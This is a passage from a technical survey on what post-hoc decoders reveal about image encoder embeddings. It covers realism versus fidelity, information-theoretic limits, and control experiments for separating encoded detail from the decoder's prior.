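FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its own original. In the world with two places, the generative decoder would get a perfect FID even with half of its balls in the wrong place. The adversarial loss trains the decoder to produce a collection of pictures that resembles real photographs, which is much the same thing FID measures.

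A decoder can reach a reconstruction FID below 1 even when much of the fine detail in its images comes from its prior. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues trained a decoder to produce 512 × 512 images from the 256 tokens that the encoder computes for a 256 × 256 image. The encoder received only a quarter as many pixels as the decoder produced, so the finest detail in the output must have come from the decoder prior. The reconstruction FID was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a decoder that received 1,024 tokens computed at full resolution.

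The same caution applies to Zheng and colleagues' comparison of encoder sizes. The small DINOv2 has half as many numbers per token as the base model, but its FID was only slightly worse (0.52 against 0.49). They infer that even small encoders preserve enough low-level detail. They may be right, but a strong decoder that fills in missing detail convincingly would produce the same result.

Pixel scores for a different decoder of DINOv2-B features are much worse. Ghosh, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *DINO Forcing Flow Models*, trained image generators that predict the DINOv2 features of the picture in progress and use this prediction to guide the next step. When given the real features of a photograph instead, one generator rebuilt the photograph with a PSNR of 16.86 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 per cent of the full brightness range. A version that works directly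 on pixels reached 14.33 decibels. The first generator has an FID of 2.47 in ordinary use, so a decoder can produce realistic images even when it matches the original pixels poorly. The PSNR scores don't set a limit on what DINOv2 retains, because the generators received real features in only 5 per cent of training steps and because they sample, which lowers PSNR by up to three decibels.

Zheng and colleagues also dealt with off-distribution latents, because their generator's tokens differ slightly from any that the encoder computes. A decoder trained only on exact embeddings handles such tokens poorly, so they added Gaussian noise of random strength to the embeddings while training the decoder. This improved generated images (FID 4.28 instead of 4.81) but made reconstructions of real photographs slightly worse (0.57 instead of 0.49), because the noise also hides fine detail. The same trade-off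 applies when decoding a predictor's output.

### Comparing encoders through a squared-error decoder

For interpretation, it may be better to leave out LPIPS and the discriminator and accept blur. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct 115,000 COCO photographs from the patch tokens of frozen encoders, using squared error alone. They mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share an architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2's training added writing captions, predicting hidden parts of the image, and self-distillation, in which the network learns from a slowly changing copy of itself.

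The team scored each reconstruction by embedding it and the original with a separate encoder, either CLIP or a large SigLIP2, and measuring the similarity of the two embeddings. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher than SigLIP's with both scoring encoders and at all four image sizes tested, from 224 to 512 pixels. Statistical tests on 1,000 photographs gave very small p-values, so the advantage was consistent across images but not necessarily large. The comparison is fairly clean, although SigLIP was trained on an English-only part of a dataset and SigLIP2 on a multilingual part of it. The result supports the team's conclusion that training on image tasks makes an encoder retain more of the image. The score measures general resemblance rather than pixel accuracy, so it doesn't show which details SigLIP lost.

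The wider ranking adds five versions of CLIP, the segmentation model SAM, DINOv2 and two InternViT models to the SigLIP family, and is harder to interpret. Encoders that take larger images did better, and so did encoders trained on image tasks, but the two groups largely overlap. All five CLIP versions take 224-pixel images, while DINOv2 takes 518 and SAM 1,024. In a larger input, each 16 × 16 patch covers a smaller piece of the scene, so there is less to encode in it. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect image size rather than training.

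Allakhverdov and colleagues then used the decoder to study how the features encode colour. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for a matrix Q that turns the token f of any patch into the token of the same patch in the swapped photograph. Swapping twice restores the photograph, so they required Q to undo itself as well as to preserve lengths:

f* = Qf, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

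Such a matrix reverses the vector along some directions and leaves it unchanged along the others. To test it, they applied Q to the tokens of new photographs and decoded the result. The pictures were nearly identical to those decoded from photographs whose channels they had actually swapped. This is a good control because both pictures come from the same decoder and share its faults. When they fitted a matrix without either requirement, its eigenvalues still lay close to +1 and −1, so the requirements had not forced the result.

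The paper calls these operations rotations and concludes that colour edits in general correspond to orthogonal (length-preserving) transformations, but it shows this only for the swap. Weakening the blue channel needed a matrix that shrinks some directions, which cannot be orthogonal. Another matrix turned the tokens of grey photographs into those of coloured ones. The decoded pictures had plausible colours for skin, grass and sky but were less reliable for things that come in many colours. This fits with the averaging in a least-squares fit. The matrix learns which colour usually goes with a kind of object, so the decoded colours come from typical photographs and not from the grey one.

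### Inverting an encoder without training a decoder

Allakhverdov and colleagues trace the older method, adjusting pixels until the embedding matches, to Mahendran and Vedaldi, who applied it to convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and Brox later replaced this slow search with a trained decoder. The search minimises

‖f(x) − z‖² + λ · R(x)

over the image x, where R is a penalty on unnatural images. It needs no training set, but the result depends on R. Suppose the encoder in the ball example returned just the sum of the two brightness values. The images (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would then match equally well, and R would settle which one comes out. A common choice of R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that smooth images score best, and it would select the two half-bright balls.

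Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, used this kind of search to compare their own self-supervised method with DINO, both trained on a ResNet-50. They started from a 28 × 28 canvas and enlarged it in steps to 224 × 224, with 4,000 updates at each of five sizes. They measured the match by cosine distance, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, shifted the image at random and occasionally blurred it. DINO's embeddings produced realistic collages with repeated objects, including a boat in the sky and extra cats. This is probably partly because ResNet-50 averages over positions, so the embedding contains little information about where an object is or how often it appears. Hypersolid's embeddings produced painterly scenes with one boat in the sea, but the boat had a red funnel that was not in the photograph.

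No decoder had learned from photographs what boats look like, so the invented funnel must have come from the encoder. The team suggests that Hypersolid gives many related images nearly the same embedding, so a boat with a funnel matches the embedding about as well as one without. They add that they looked at only a few images.

The deep image prior, introduced by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, is a popular alternative to penalties on pixels. An untrained convolutional network g turns a fixed random input into an image, and the search adjusts the weights of g instead of the pixels until f(g) matches z. Convolutional networks produce smooth, coherent structures more readily than pixel noise, so the architecture serves as a mild prior without any training images.

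### How much disturbance an embedding tolerates

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, used the deep image prior to measure how far they could move an embedding before the image was lost. They chose it over a pretrained generator because a generator would have introduced biases from its training data. They took 64 ImageNet photographs, computed the features h at many layers of several networks, and added random noise. They measured the disturbance by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. To reach a distance of c, the noise needs a variance of about

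σ² = Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

At c = 0.7 the noise has ten times the variance of the features, and at c = 0.8 it has 24 times. The team then searched for an image that matched the noisy features and counted the original as recovered if the two images' pixels were within a correlation distance of 0.1. They define representation size as the largest disturbance that still allows recovery.

For VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, the representation size was 0.81 in the first layer, 0.73 in the first layer of the third block, 0.40 in the fourth block and 0.11 in the fifth. So in the early layers, the search recovered images from features that were mostly noise. To check how much of this was due to the deep image prior, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the photographs themselves and restored them with the prior alone. This gave a size of 0.32, so the prior explains some, but not most,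 of the tolerance in the early layers.

The likely reason is redundancy. VGG19's first layer computes 64 numbers for each pixel, which has only three colour values. Most random changes to those 64 numbers match no change in the image, so the search in effect ignores them. Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 simulated neurons that all respond to a single variable, position on a line. Noise in the 100 responses rarely moves the best-fitting position far.

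They conclude that networks can form abstract features without discarding the details of the input. The early and middle layers support this, but the fifth block tolerated less noise than the photographs themselves did, and most post-hoc decoders work on a network's last layers. The method also has failures. With the deep image prior, inversions of CLIP often came out as a single uniform colour at every layer, which reflects the search more than CLIP. Pictures of pure random noise had a representation size of zero in all of VGG19's layers. The team links this to what the network has learned, but the deep image prior itself resists producing such pictures.

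For decoding predictions, the more important limit is that Onoo and colleagues added random noise. A predictor's errors are not random in this way, because they can shift an embedding towards that of a different but plausible scene. A small error in the latent can be enough to move a ball from left to right, and inversion will then return a clean picture of the ball in the wrong place.

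## How a decoder fills in what the embedding does not contain

Bayes' rule separates the embedding's contribution to a decoded image from that of the decoder prior. An ideal generative decoder samples from

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) · p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(z | x), the probability that image x produces embedding z, belongs to the encoder. For a frozen encoder f with no randomness, it is 1 if f(x) = z and 0 otherwise. The factor p(x) is how common image x is, which the decoder learns from its training data. So the encoder determines which images are possible, and the training data determine how often the decoder draws each of them. If images x₁ and x₂ share an embedding, an ideal decoder draws them in the ratio p(x₁) : p(x₂), whatever the encoder is like.

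Suppose an embedding records that a photograph shows a dog but nothing about the background, and 90 per cent of the dogs in the training data stand on grass. An ideal decoder would draw grass nine times out of ten, even if the real dog stood on a carpet. A decoder trained on photographs from a ski resort would draw mostly snow from the same embedding.

Some methods for repairing blurred or incomplete photographs keep the two factors separate. Diffusion Posterior Sampling, which *HalluGen* (2025) builds on, uses a diffusion model of ordinary images as p(x) and steers each sampling step towards images that agree with the damaged photograph. *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) contrasts such methods with conditional generators, which take the damaged photograph as an input. RCDM is a conditional generator, so its weights mix the two factors, and changing its prior requires retraining.

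### What decoding cannot add

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H(X), the average number of bits needed to specify X. Whether a training dog stands on grass has an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than a coin toss because the answer is usually yes. Mutual information is the amount by which the embedding reduces the uncertainty:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

The decoder sees the original X only through Z, so its output X̂ obeys the data-processing inequality:

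I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; Z)

This holds for any decoder, however large, and whether or not it uses random noise. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that a decoder does create information in another sense, because it can turn one message into several different ones, but the choice between them adds no information about anything earlier in the chain. When the decoder picks a ground for the dog, it generates 0.47 bits, none of which are about the real photograph.

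The picture can still match the original by chance. If 90 per cent of the originals contain grass, and the decoder draws grass 90 per cent of the time without any information from the embedding, the two will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. A decoder that always drew grass would be right in 90 per cent. Agreement with the original is therefore evidence about the embedding only if it exceeds what the prior achieves alone.

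If a deterministic encoder gives every photograph a different embedding, even if the difference is only in some distant decimal place, z identifies the photograph exactly and strictly speaking nothing is missing. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh and leaky ReLU, the mutual information between input and embedding is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs to these networks, it is a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, so a random network scores as well as a trained one. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that the quantity is meaningful only if something in the network, such as noise, discards information. A useful account of what an embedding contains therefore has to ignore tiny differences, which one can do by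 adding a little noise to z before measuring.

### Retained, recoverable and used

The slightly noisy embedding retains a property G of the image, such as the ground, if it has positive mutual information with G. By this definition, even the embedding that records only "dog" retains the ground, because dogs stand on grass more often than ships do. Usually the question is whether z records more about the ground than the subject S of the photograph implies. I(G; Z | S) measures this, and it is zero in the example.

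Recoverable information depends on who is reading the embedding. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it for a chosen family V of predictors, which could be all linear probes or all decoders of a certain design:

H_V(G | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log f(G | Z)]

I_V(Z → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G | Z)

The first line is the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach given the embedding, and H_V(G) is the lowest without it. Xu and colleagues require that members of V can ignore their input, so the result is never negative on average. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals mutual information.

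An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can extract almost none of it. Decryption increases the usable information, I_V. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

In principle, a representation can retain information that no efficient procedure can recover. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) compares a random string of n bits with a scrambled version that contains the same information. Given the original string, a fast procedure can tell whether any chosen subset of its bits has an even or odd sum, but given only the scrambled version, no efficient procedure does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, meaning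 scramblings that are easy to apply but hard to undo, as most cryptographers believe. Trained encoders are not designed to hide anything, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that information can be present even if every decoder tried has failed to extract it.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the recoverable information can be negative for a single image. Suppose snow covers the ground in 5 per cent of all photographs but only 1 per cent of dog photographs. If the image shows a dog on snow, learning "dog" makes snow five times less probable, a loss of 2.3 bits, so the decoder would be more likely to draw snow if it ignored the embedding.

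A model uses information in its embedding z if changing only that information changes what the model does. Suppose a classifier's score is w · z, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and changes to the ground in an image shift z only along a direction u with w · u = 0. A decoder could then recover the ground perfectly even though it never affects the score, so decoding alone cannot show that the model uses the information.

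*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats reconstruction of the input as the most demanding task on which to compare two models. It finds that if two embeddings contain the same information about the input, they contain the same information for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The converse fails, because two models can be equally good at a task after discarding different irrelevant details. Two world models whose decoded pictures look different may therefore be equally good for planning. The paper also finds that a limited reader can extract different information from two embeddings even when a more flexible reader extracts the same information from both, so whether two models represent the same things depends on the choice of V.

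### Testing the reading rule on the dog

According to the reading rule of Bordes and colleagues, the embedding encodes whatever all the samples share. With the embedding that records only "dog", the probability that all n samples show grass is 0.9ⁿ:

| Samples | Probability that all show grass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.48 |
| 28 | 0.052 |
| 29 | 0.047 |

Suppose an embedding records a dog but not its background, and the decoder draws grass as often as it appeared behind dogs in training. If every sample shows grass, a reader may wrongly conclude that the embedding encodes it. If 90 per cent of training dogs stood on grass, it takes 29 samples to bring the chance of this mistake below 5 per cent. If 99 per cent did, it takes 299. In practice nobody knows the percentage beforehand, and strong guidance can raise it further. If the decoder draws grass every time, more samples will never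 expose the mistake.

A photograph of a dog on snow can show with fewer samples whether the embedding records the ground. If it doesn't, the samples from this photograph will also show grass 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that three of them all show snow is at most 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Three snowy samples are therefore much stronger evidence that the embedding records the ground than seven grassy samples from a photograph of a dog on grass.

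The two photographs should show the same dog and differ only in the ground. If one shows a husky on snow and the other a spaniel on a different ground, the embedding may record only the breed, and the decoder may add snow because huskies in its training data often stood on it.

Embeddings can also record a property weakly. Suppose 90 per cent of dog photographs show grass, and z contains a cue about the ground that is right for 80 per cent of photographs. When the cue points away from grass, the odds of grass are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4, so 69 per cent of samples still show grass. When the cue points to grass, 97 per cent do. Most samples show grass in both cases, so the cue can be detected only by comparing the two percentages.

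Variation between samples doesn't have this problem, because a strong prior makes samples more alike. Bordes and colleagues report that samples from self-supervised embeddings kept many details of the background, while samples from supervised embeddings did not appear to preserve it. Both decoders were trained on ImageNet, so the difference probably comes from the encoders. But, as with the street maps, the supervised embedding may still contain information that RCDM couldn't recover.

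### How real decoders miss the ideal

A trained decoder samples from its own distribution q(x | z), which only approximates p(x | z). If training minimises −log q, the average loss has two parts:

E[−log q(x | z)] = H(X | Z) + E[KL(p(x | z) ‖ q(x | z))]

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once z is known, which no decoder can reduce. The second is the decoder's error. It is expressed as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are equal.

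If a decoder uses too little of the embedding z, its samples vary too much, and z seems to contain less information than it does. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained decoders on the layers of small image classifiers. Their decoder, PixelCNN++, generates an image one pixel value at a time. For the last hidden layer of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, they re-encoded the samples and compared the results with the target embedding. A random sample's embedding was further from the target (0.74) than the embedding of the most similar training photograph (0.53). Even the closest of ten samples was slightly further away (0.58) than that photograph, so the decoder was producing images that didn't fit the embedding.

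When a decoder's samples vary too little, the embedding seems to contain more information than it does. Nash and colleagues compared their samples with those of SGAN, an earlier decoder with an adversarial loss, whose samples varied much less. SGAN's loss included a term that rewards variety, because the decoder otherwise tended to return the same output every time. Nash and colleagues object that there is no principled way to set the weight of this term, which controls how much the embedding appears to determine. Training on −log q partly prevents the lack of variety, since the loss becomes very large when q gives a real image almost no probability.

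A decoder that returned the single most probable image could return an atypical one. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, tested this on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, to which they had added one blank picture for every ten digits. As the noise increased, the most probable image was more often a blank, even though most of the pictures were digits. All blanks are identical, while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so any particular digit image is much less common than the blank.

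Embeddings outside the training range pose a different problem. If no image has the embedding z, then p(z | x) is zero for all x and there is no correct distribution to approximate. Some extrapolation still works. Given the embedding of a Wikimedia photograph unlike those in ImageNet, RCDM produced images with some of the photograph's characteristics. RCDM's training loss doesn't guarantee this, and neither does a regression decoder's pixel loss.

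Even an ideal decoder invents detail. *HalluGen* deliberately creates invented detail to test methods for detecting it. It alters a restored image so that the image differs more from the true one but still agrees with the measurement. The paper calls the result an extrinsic hallucination. For an embedding, the equivalent is an image that shows the wrong ground but that f still maps to exactly the right z. Re-encoding the image cannot expose this error, so the practical tests have to look for it in other ways.

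### Measuring information with a likelihood

If a decoder can compute the probability of an image, its loss also measures what the embedding contains. The KL term is never negative, so the average loss is at least H(X | Z). Nash and colleagues use this to bound the mutual information from below:

I(X; Z) ≥ H(X) − E[−log q(x | z)]

The entropy of the images, H(X), is unknown, but it is the same for every encoder given the same images, so they compared encoders by the second term alone. Their test images were digits shifted, rotated and distorted at random on a 40 × 40 canvas. They tested the effect of global pooling, which merges information from all positions in the image. The loss was 699.6 nats for a convolutional network without pooling and 704.0 with it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimate that pooling discards about 4.5 nats, which is the information needed to identify one of 90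 equally likely positions.

With pooling, the digit's position varied from sample to sample, but its style and rotation stayed the same. For the pooled network, a regression decoder produced only a blur, which did not show that style and rotation had survived.

The number alone would be weak evidence, because each loss includes the error of its own decoder and the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. If the decoder for the pooled network happened to be 4.5 nats worse, which is less than one per cent of its loss, that would account for the whole difference. The method also assumes discrete inputs, such as 8-bit pixels, since the mutual information may otherwise be infinite, and it needs a decoder that computes exact probabilities. Bordes and colleagues note that PixelCNN++ falls short on high-resolution images and that most work with it uses 32 × 32 pixels.

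Nash and colleagues could also have estimated H(X) by training a second decoder without the embedding. The difference between the two losses would be Xu and colleagues' recoverable information for this family of decoders. It would no longer be a lower bound on the retained information, because each loss overestimates its entropy by an unknown amount. But Xu and colleagues prove that, if the family isn't too complex, recoverable information can be estimated from a limited number of examples, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that number. Mutual information, by contrast, is notoriously hard to estimate for data with as many dimensions as images.

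Large differences in nats can be invisible in the samples. In Nash and colleagues' classifiers, the bound dropped most between the first and second convolutional layers, but the samples became much more varied only in later layers. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. Whether a dog stands on grass is less than half a bit of information, so an embedding could lose it with almost no effect on the likelihood.

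### Realism and fidelity

Blau and Michaeli proved that an image can't in general be both as accurate and as realistic as possible when the input leaves something open. They studied image restoration, but the argument also applies to an embedding z. Fidelity is the average distortion between the original and the output, E[Δ(X, X̂)], for any measure Δ. Realism is the distance d between the distribution of real images and that of the outputs. If d is the total variation distance, an ideal observer who has to tell a real image from an output succeeds with probability ½ + ½d, so a distance of zero reduces the observer to guessing. The trade-off is the best realism available at each level of distortion D:

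P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

P(D) never increases as the permitted distortion grows. If d is convex in its second argument, as most common measures are, then P(D) is also convex. This is because choosing at random between two decoders for each image gives the average of their distortions and, by the convexity of d, a distance no greater than the average of theirs. As a result, the last small gain in either accuracy or realism requires a large loss in the other.

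Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. None combined the lowest error with the greatest realism, even when error was measured using network features. The most realistic algorithms had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, or about twice the squared error, which matches the doubling expected of a perfect generative decoder.

Perfect realism at most doubles the minimum squared error, and sometimes the increase is much smaller. Let x be a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let z be x plus independent noise of variance 1. The best guess, z/2, has a squared error of 0.5, and a random draw from p(x | z) has an error of 1.0. But z/√2 has the same distribution as x, and its error is only 0.586. A decoder that returned z/√2 would be perfectly realistic under Blau and Michaeli's definition, which compares whole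 collections of images. However, it would always return the same answer for a given z, so its outputs would not show that z leaves x uncertain.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the outputs for each observation to have the same distribution as the true images for that observation. Only a sampler from p(x | z) fully meets it, so perfect realism always comes with the full factor of two. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reports the same factor for compression when the output must match the distribution of entire sequences and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. The stricter definition suits a post-hoc decoder better, because a decoder whose outputs match the true images only as a whole collection can look perfect without showing what z leaves undetermined.

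Cohen and colleagues also define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem, based on the entropy of the image given the observation, and prove that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty of the error. With a deterministic encoder, an exact z confines x to a set with fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, so the inherent uncertainty is zero even if many images fit z. Adding a little noise to z fixes this, as it does for mutual information.

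One generative decoder can provide both the accurate picture and the realistic one. The average of n samples from p(x | z) has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/n) times the minimum, so 32 samples come within about 3 per cent of a perfect regression decoder. Chen and Khisti add that every blend of the average with a single sample gives the best possible trade-off between squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance between distributions. For interpretation, the average and a few samples are more useful together than either is alone, because the average is blurred where the samples disagree.

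## Tests that separate encoded content from the decoder's invention

No real decoder is ideal, and nobody knows how common each possible image is, so researchers have to run controls to find out where a decoded detail came from. They change the embedding, the encoder, the input or the decoder and check whether the detail changes too. Each of the eight controls below rules out some explanations but not others, so a careful study needs several.

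### Re-encoding the decoded image

The re-encoding check passes a decoded image x̂ back through the frozen encoder and compares f(x̂) with the embedding z that the decoder received. The distance between them means little without a baseline. Bordes and colleagues used ranks, on which RCDM did well. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, which checks whether the decoded image is closer to z than the nearest other photograph is.

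Their own decoder uses Stable Diffusion without further training. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, computes the estimate's embedding and adjusts the step to reduce the squared distance between that embedding and z. For 200 photographs and a supervised ResNet-50, the mean squared distance from z was 8.6 for this decoder's images, 71 for the nearest real photograph and 277 for RCDM's images. Half of the photographs came from COCO, which RCDM had not trained on, and this may partly explain its poor result. RCDM's good ranks are still compatible with this result, because an image's embedding can be far from every photograph's embedding and still be closest to the original's.

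If an image fails the check, the decoder may be weak, or there may be no natural image with that embedding. Shirahama and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities for CLIP, which places images and captions in one embedding space. Images decoded from caption embeddings were far from their targets, with a mean squared distance of 66, compared with less than 0.1 for image embeddings. Caption embeddings are about five times as long as image embeddings, but shortening them still left a distance of 2.5, about twice the distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour. Image embeddings stretched or shrunk by 20 per cent decoded well, so unusual length alone did not make the decoder fail. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real images lie near CLIP's caption embeddings. They acknowledge that a better image generator might reduce the distances, but doubt it would change this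 conclusion.

A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an encoder that discards information gives many images the same embedding. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, showed how different those images can be. A model metamer is an image or sound that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. The team started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched. They accepted a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's much better, on three measures, than those of random pairs of training examples matched each other.

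People then sorted the metamers of ten image-recognition networks into 16 categories. People's accuracy fell nearly to chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise, though the networks recognised these images as well as the originals. The result was the same for networks trained without labels and for networks that recognise speech. An image that looks like noise can therefore pass the re-encoding check.

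Different search methods find different matching images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients and found images that the late layers of a standard network represent like the original. Other networks recognised these images far more often than metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several networks at once and got natural-looking metamers even from late layers. Recognisable and unrecognisable images can share an embedding, so the check cannot distinguish them.

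A diffusion decoder favours natural-looking images, but those images can still match z and be unrecognisable. Three graduate students rated the images that Shirahama and colleagues had decoded from ResNet-50. Nearly all of the images matched z better than any other real photograph did, yet 17.1 per cent of the ratings were "unrecognisable". Comparing distances to z is also less informative for this kind of decoder, because the decoder minimises that distance.

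An image that looks right can also fail the check. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) made barely visible changes to four AI-generated paintings, moving no pixel value by more than 5 per cent of the full range. Their CLIP embeddings, which all have length 1, moved by 0.21 to 0.47 along the main directions of the dataset. A good picture also doesn't prove that z was correct, since Onoo and colleagues recovered images from features that were mostly noise. The check has to compare embeddings, because comparing pictures by eye can mislead in both directions.

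### Withholding the embedding

To see what the decoder prior produces alone, researchers can shuffle the embeddings so that the decoder gets z from another photograph, replace them with a constant such as the average embedding, or train a second decoder that never receives an embedding. An advantage of shuffling is that the decoder still gets a real embedding, whereas a vector of zeros may be off-distribution and produce strange pictures for that reason alone.

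In the dog example, where 90 per cent of the photographs show grass, decoded and original images agree about the ground 82 per cent of the time even if z doesn't record it. In that case, shuffling the embeddings among dog photographs would also give 82 per cent, which would show that the agreement came from the decoder's prior. If shuffling lowered the agreement, z would have to contain some information about the ground. Shuffling among all photographs is a weaker test, because the agreement would fall even if z recorded only "dog".

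The class-name baseline of Neukirch and colleagues is a version of this control. ResNet-50's top prediction matched the prompt for 68 per cent of images generated from the class name alone, and matched an earlier prediction for 63 per cent of images decoded from the network's whole feature map. These measures differ slightly, but a class match on its own is clearly poor evidence that the decoder is reading fine detail. In brain decoding, researchers shuffle the brain scans for the same purpose.

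### Decoding a random encoder

Bordes and colleagues compared trained encoders with a random one on only two images. To use this comparison as a control, researchers need to train the same decoder architecture on each encoder, with the same data and training time, and score many images.

*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) trains a model to predict brain scans from pictures, then uses the predicted scans as extra training data for brain decoders. The extra data helped the decoders when the model built its predictions on frozen DINOv2 features. For this control, the paper replaced DINOv2 with a frozen network with random weights, and the decoders gained almost nothing, so the benefit came from what DINOv2 had learned.

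If an image decoder recovers a detail better from a trained encoder's embeddings than from a random encoder's, training made that detail easier to recover. Worse recovery doesn't show that the detail is missing. A random encoder has never been trained to ignore colour, for example, so its embedding may preserve colour better than a trained encoder's, even if the trained embedding still records it.

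### Changing one attribute of the input

Researchers can also encode two inputs that differ in a single attribute, such as a dog on grass and the same dog on snow, and check whether the decoded images differ in the same way. A matching difference can't come from the decoder's prior, but the lack of one proves little.

Allakhverdov and colleagues, who swapped the red and blue channels of photographs, set two conditions for this kind of comparison. The decoder's own distortions must be smaller than the change the edit makes, which is easily true of a swap that affects the whole image. The decoder must also learn about the edit only through the encoder, so they used separate photographs to train the decoder and to fit the matrix that performs the swap in the embedding.

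Passing the test does not rule out that the edit changed something else as well. This is a serious risk if researchers create the pairs with an AI image editor. Asperti found that CLIP embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings separate along their main directions, even though CLIP was not trained to tell them apart. The separation remained after conversion to grey, cropping and heavy reduction in size. If one picture in a pair is an untouched photograph and the other comes from an editor, their embeddings may differ because of invisible traces. Rendering both pictures with the same software avoids this, as does running both through the editor.

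### Inputs the decoder has not trained on

A decoder cannot rely on its training data to produce something that was rare or absent there. If a decoder trained on photographs draws a blue banana from the embedding of a blue banana, the colour must have come from the embedding. If the decoder fails, researchers can train a second one on the new kind of image, as Bordes and colleagues did with street maps, to check whether the first decoder caused the failure.

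Neukirch and colleagues tried a mild version of this test on random artworks from the BAID dataset, using a decoder trained on ImageNet to decode ConvNeXt features. The reconstructions kept the artworks' content, but their style differed from the originals more than it did in reconstructions of ordinary photographs. It is unclear whether ConvNeXt discarded the style or the decoder replaced it with a more familiar one.

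Pretrained generators make this control harder to set up because they have been trained on nearly every kind of picture. But a decoder pretrained on a concept may still be unable to draw it from a new kind of embedding. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* reports that brain decoders fail on a concept missing from their scan data, although their pretrained components were trained on it. The range of embeddings used to train the decoder therefore matters as well as the range of images.

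### Two decoders with different priors

If two decoders trained on different images both show a detail, one decoder's prior is less likely to explain it. This control works only if the decoders' priors differ. Suppose z records only "dog". Two decoders that each independently draw grass 90 per cent of the time will both draw it in 81 per cent of cases. If the second decoder had been trained on images from a ski resort and drew grass 2 per cent of the time, both would draw it in only 1.8 per cent of cases.

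Published examples of this control are hard to find for feature decoders. Onoo and colleagues came close when they repeated their image searches without the deep image prior and found that their main results held. Shirahama and colleagues compared their decoder with RCDM on the same ResNet-50 embeddings, though mainly to see which was better. Their decoder's images kept details that RCDM's lost, such as the red parts of a tarantula's legs and the light on a computer monitor.

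A rule that counts a detail as encoded only if both decoders show it would exclude the red legs. That may be too strict, because the original photograph had red legs and a weaker decoder can miss something that z contains. But a generator trained on many tarantula images might add red legs even if z doesn't encode them. The rule reduces false claims about what z contains but misses some true ones, and it doesn't catch details that both decoders tend to invent.

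### Probes and control tasks

A probe has no image prior because it doesn't generate images, but it can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They studied ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from that vector.

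In the control task, every distinct word in the vocabulary has a random label from the same 45 categories as the real task. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left the real-task accuracy at 97.2. Dropout, the most popular method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

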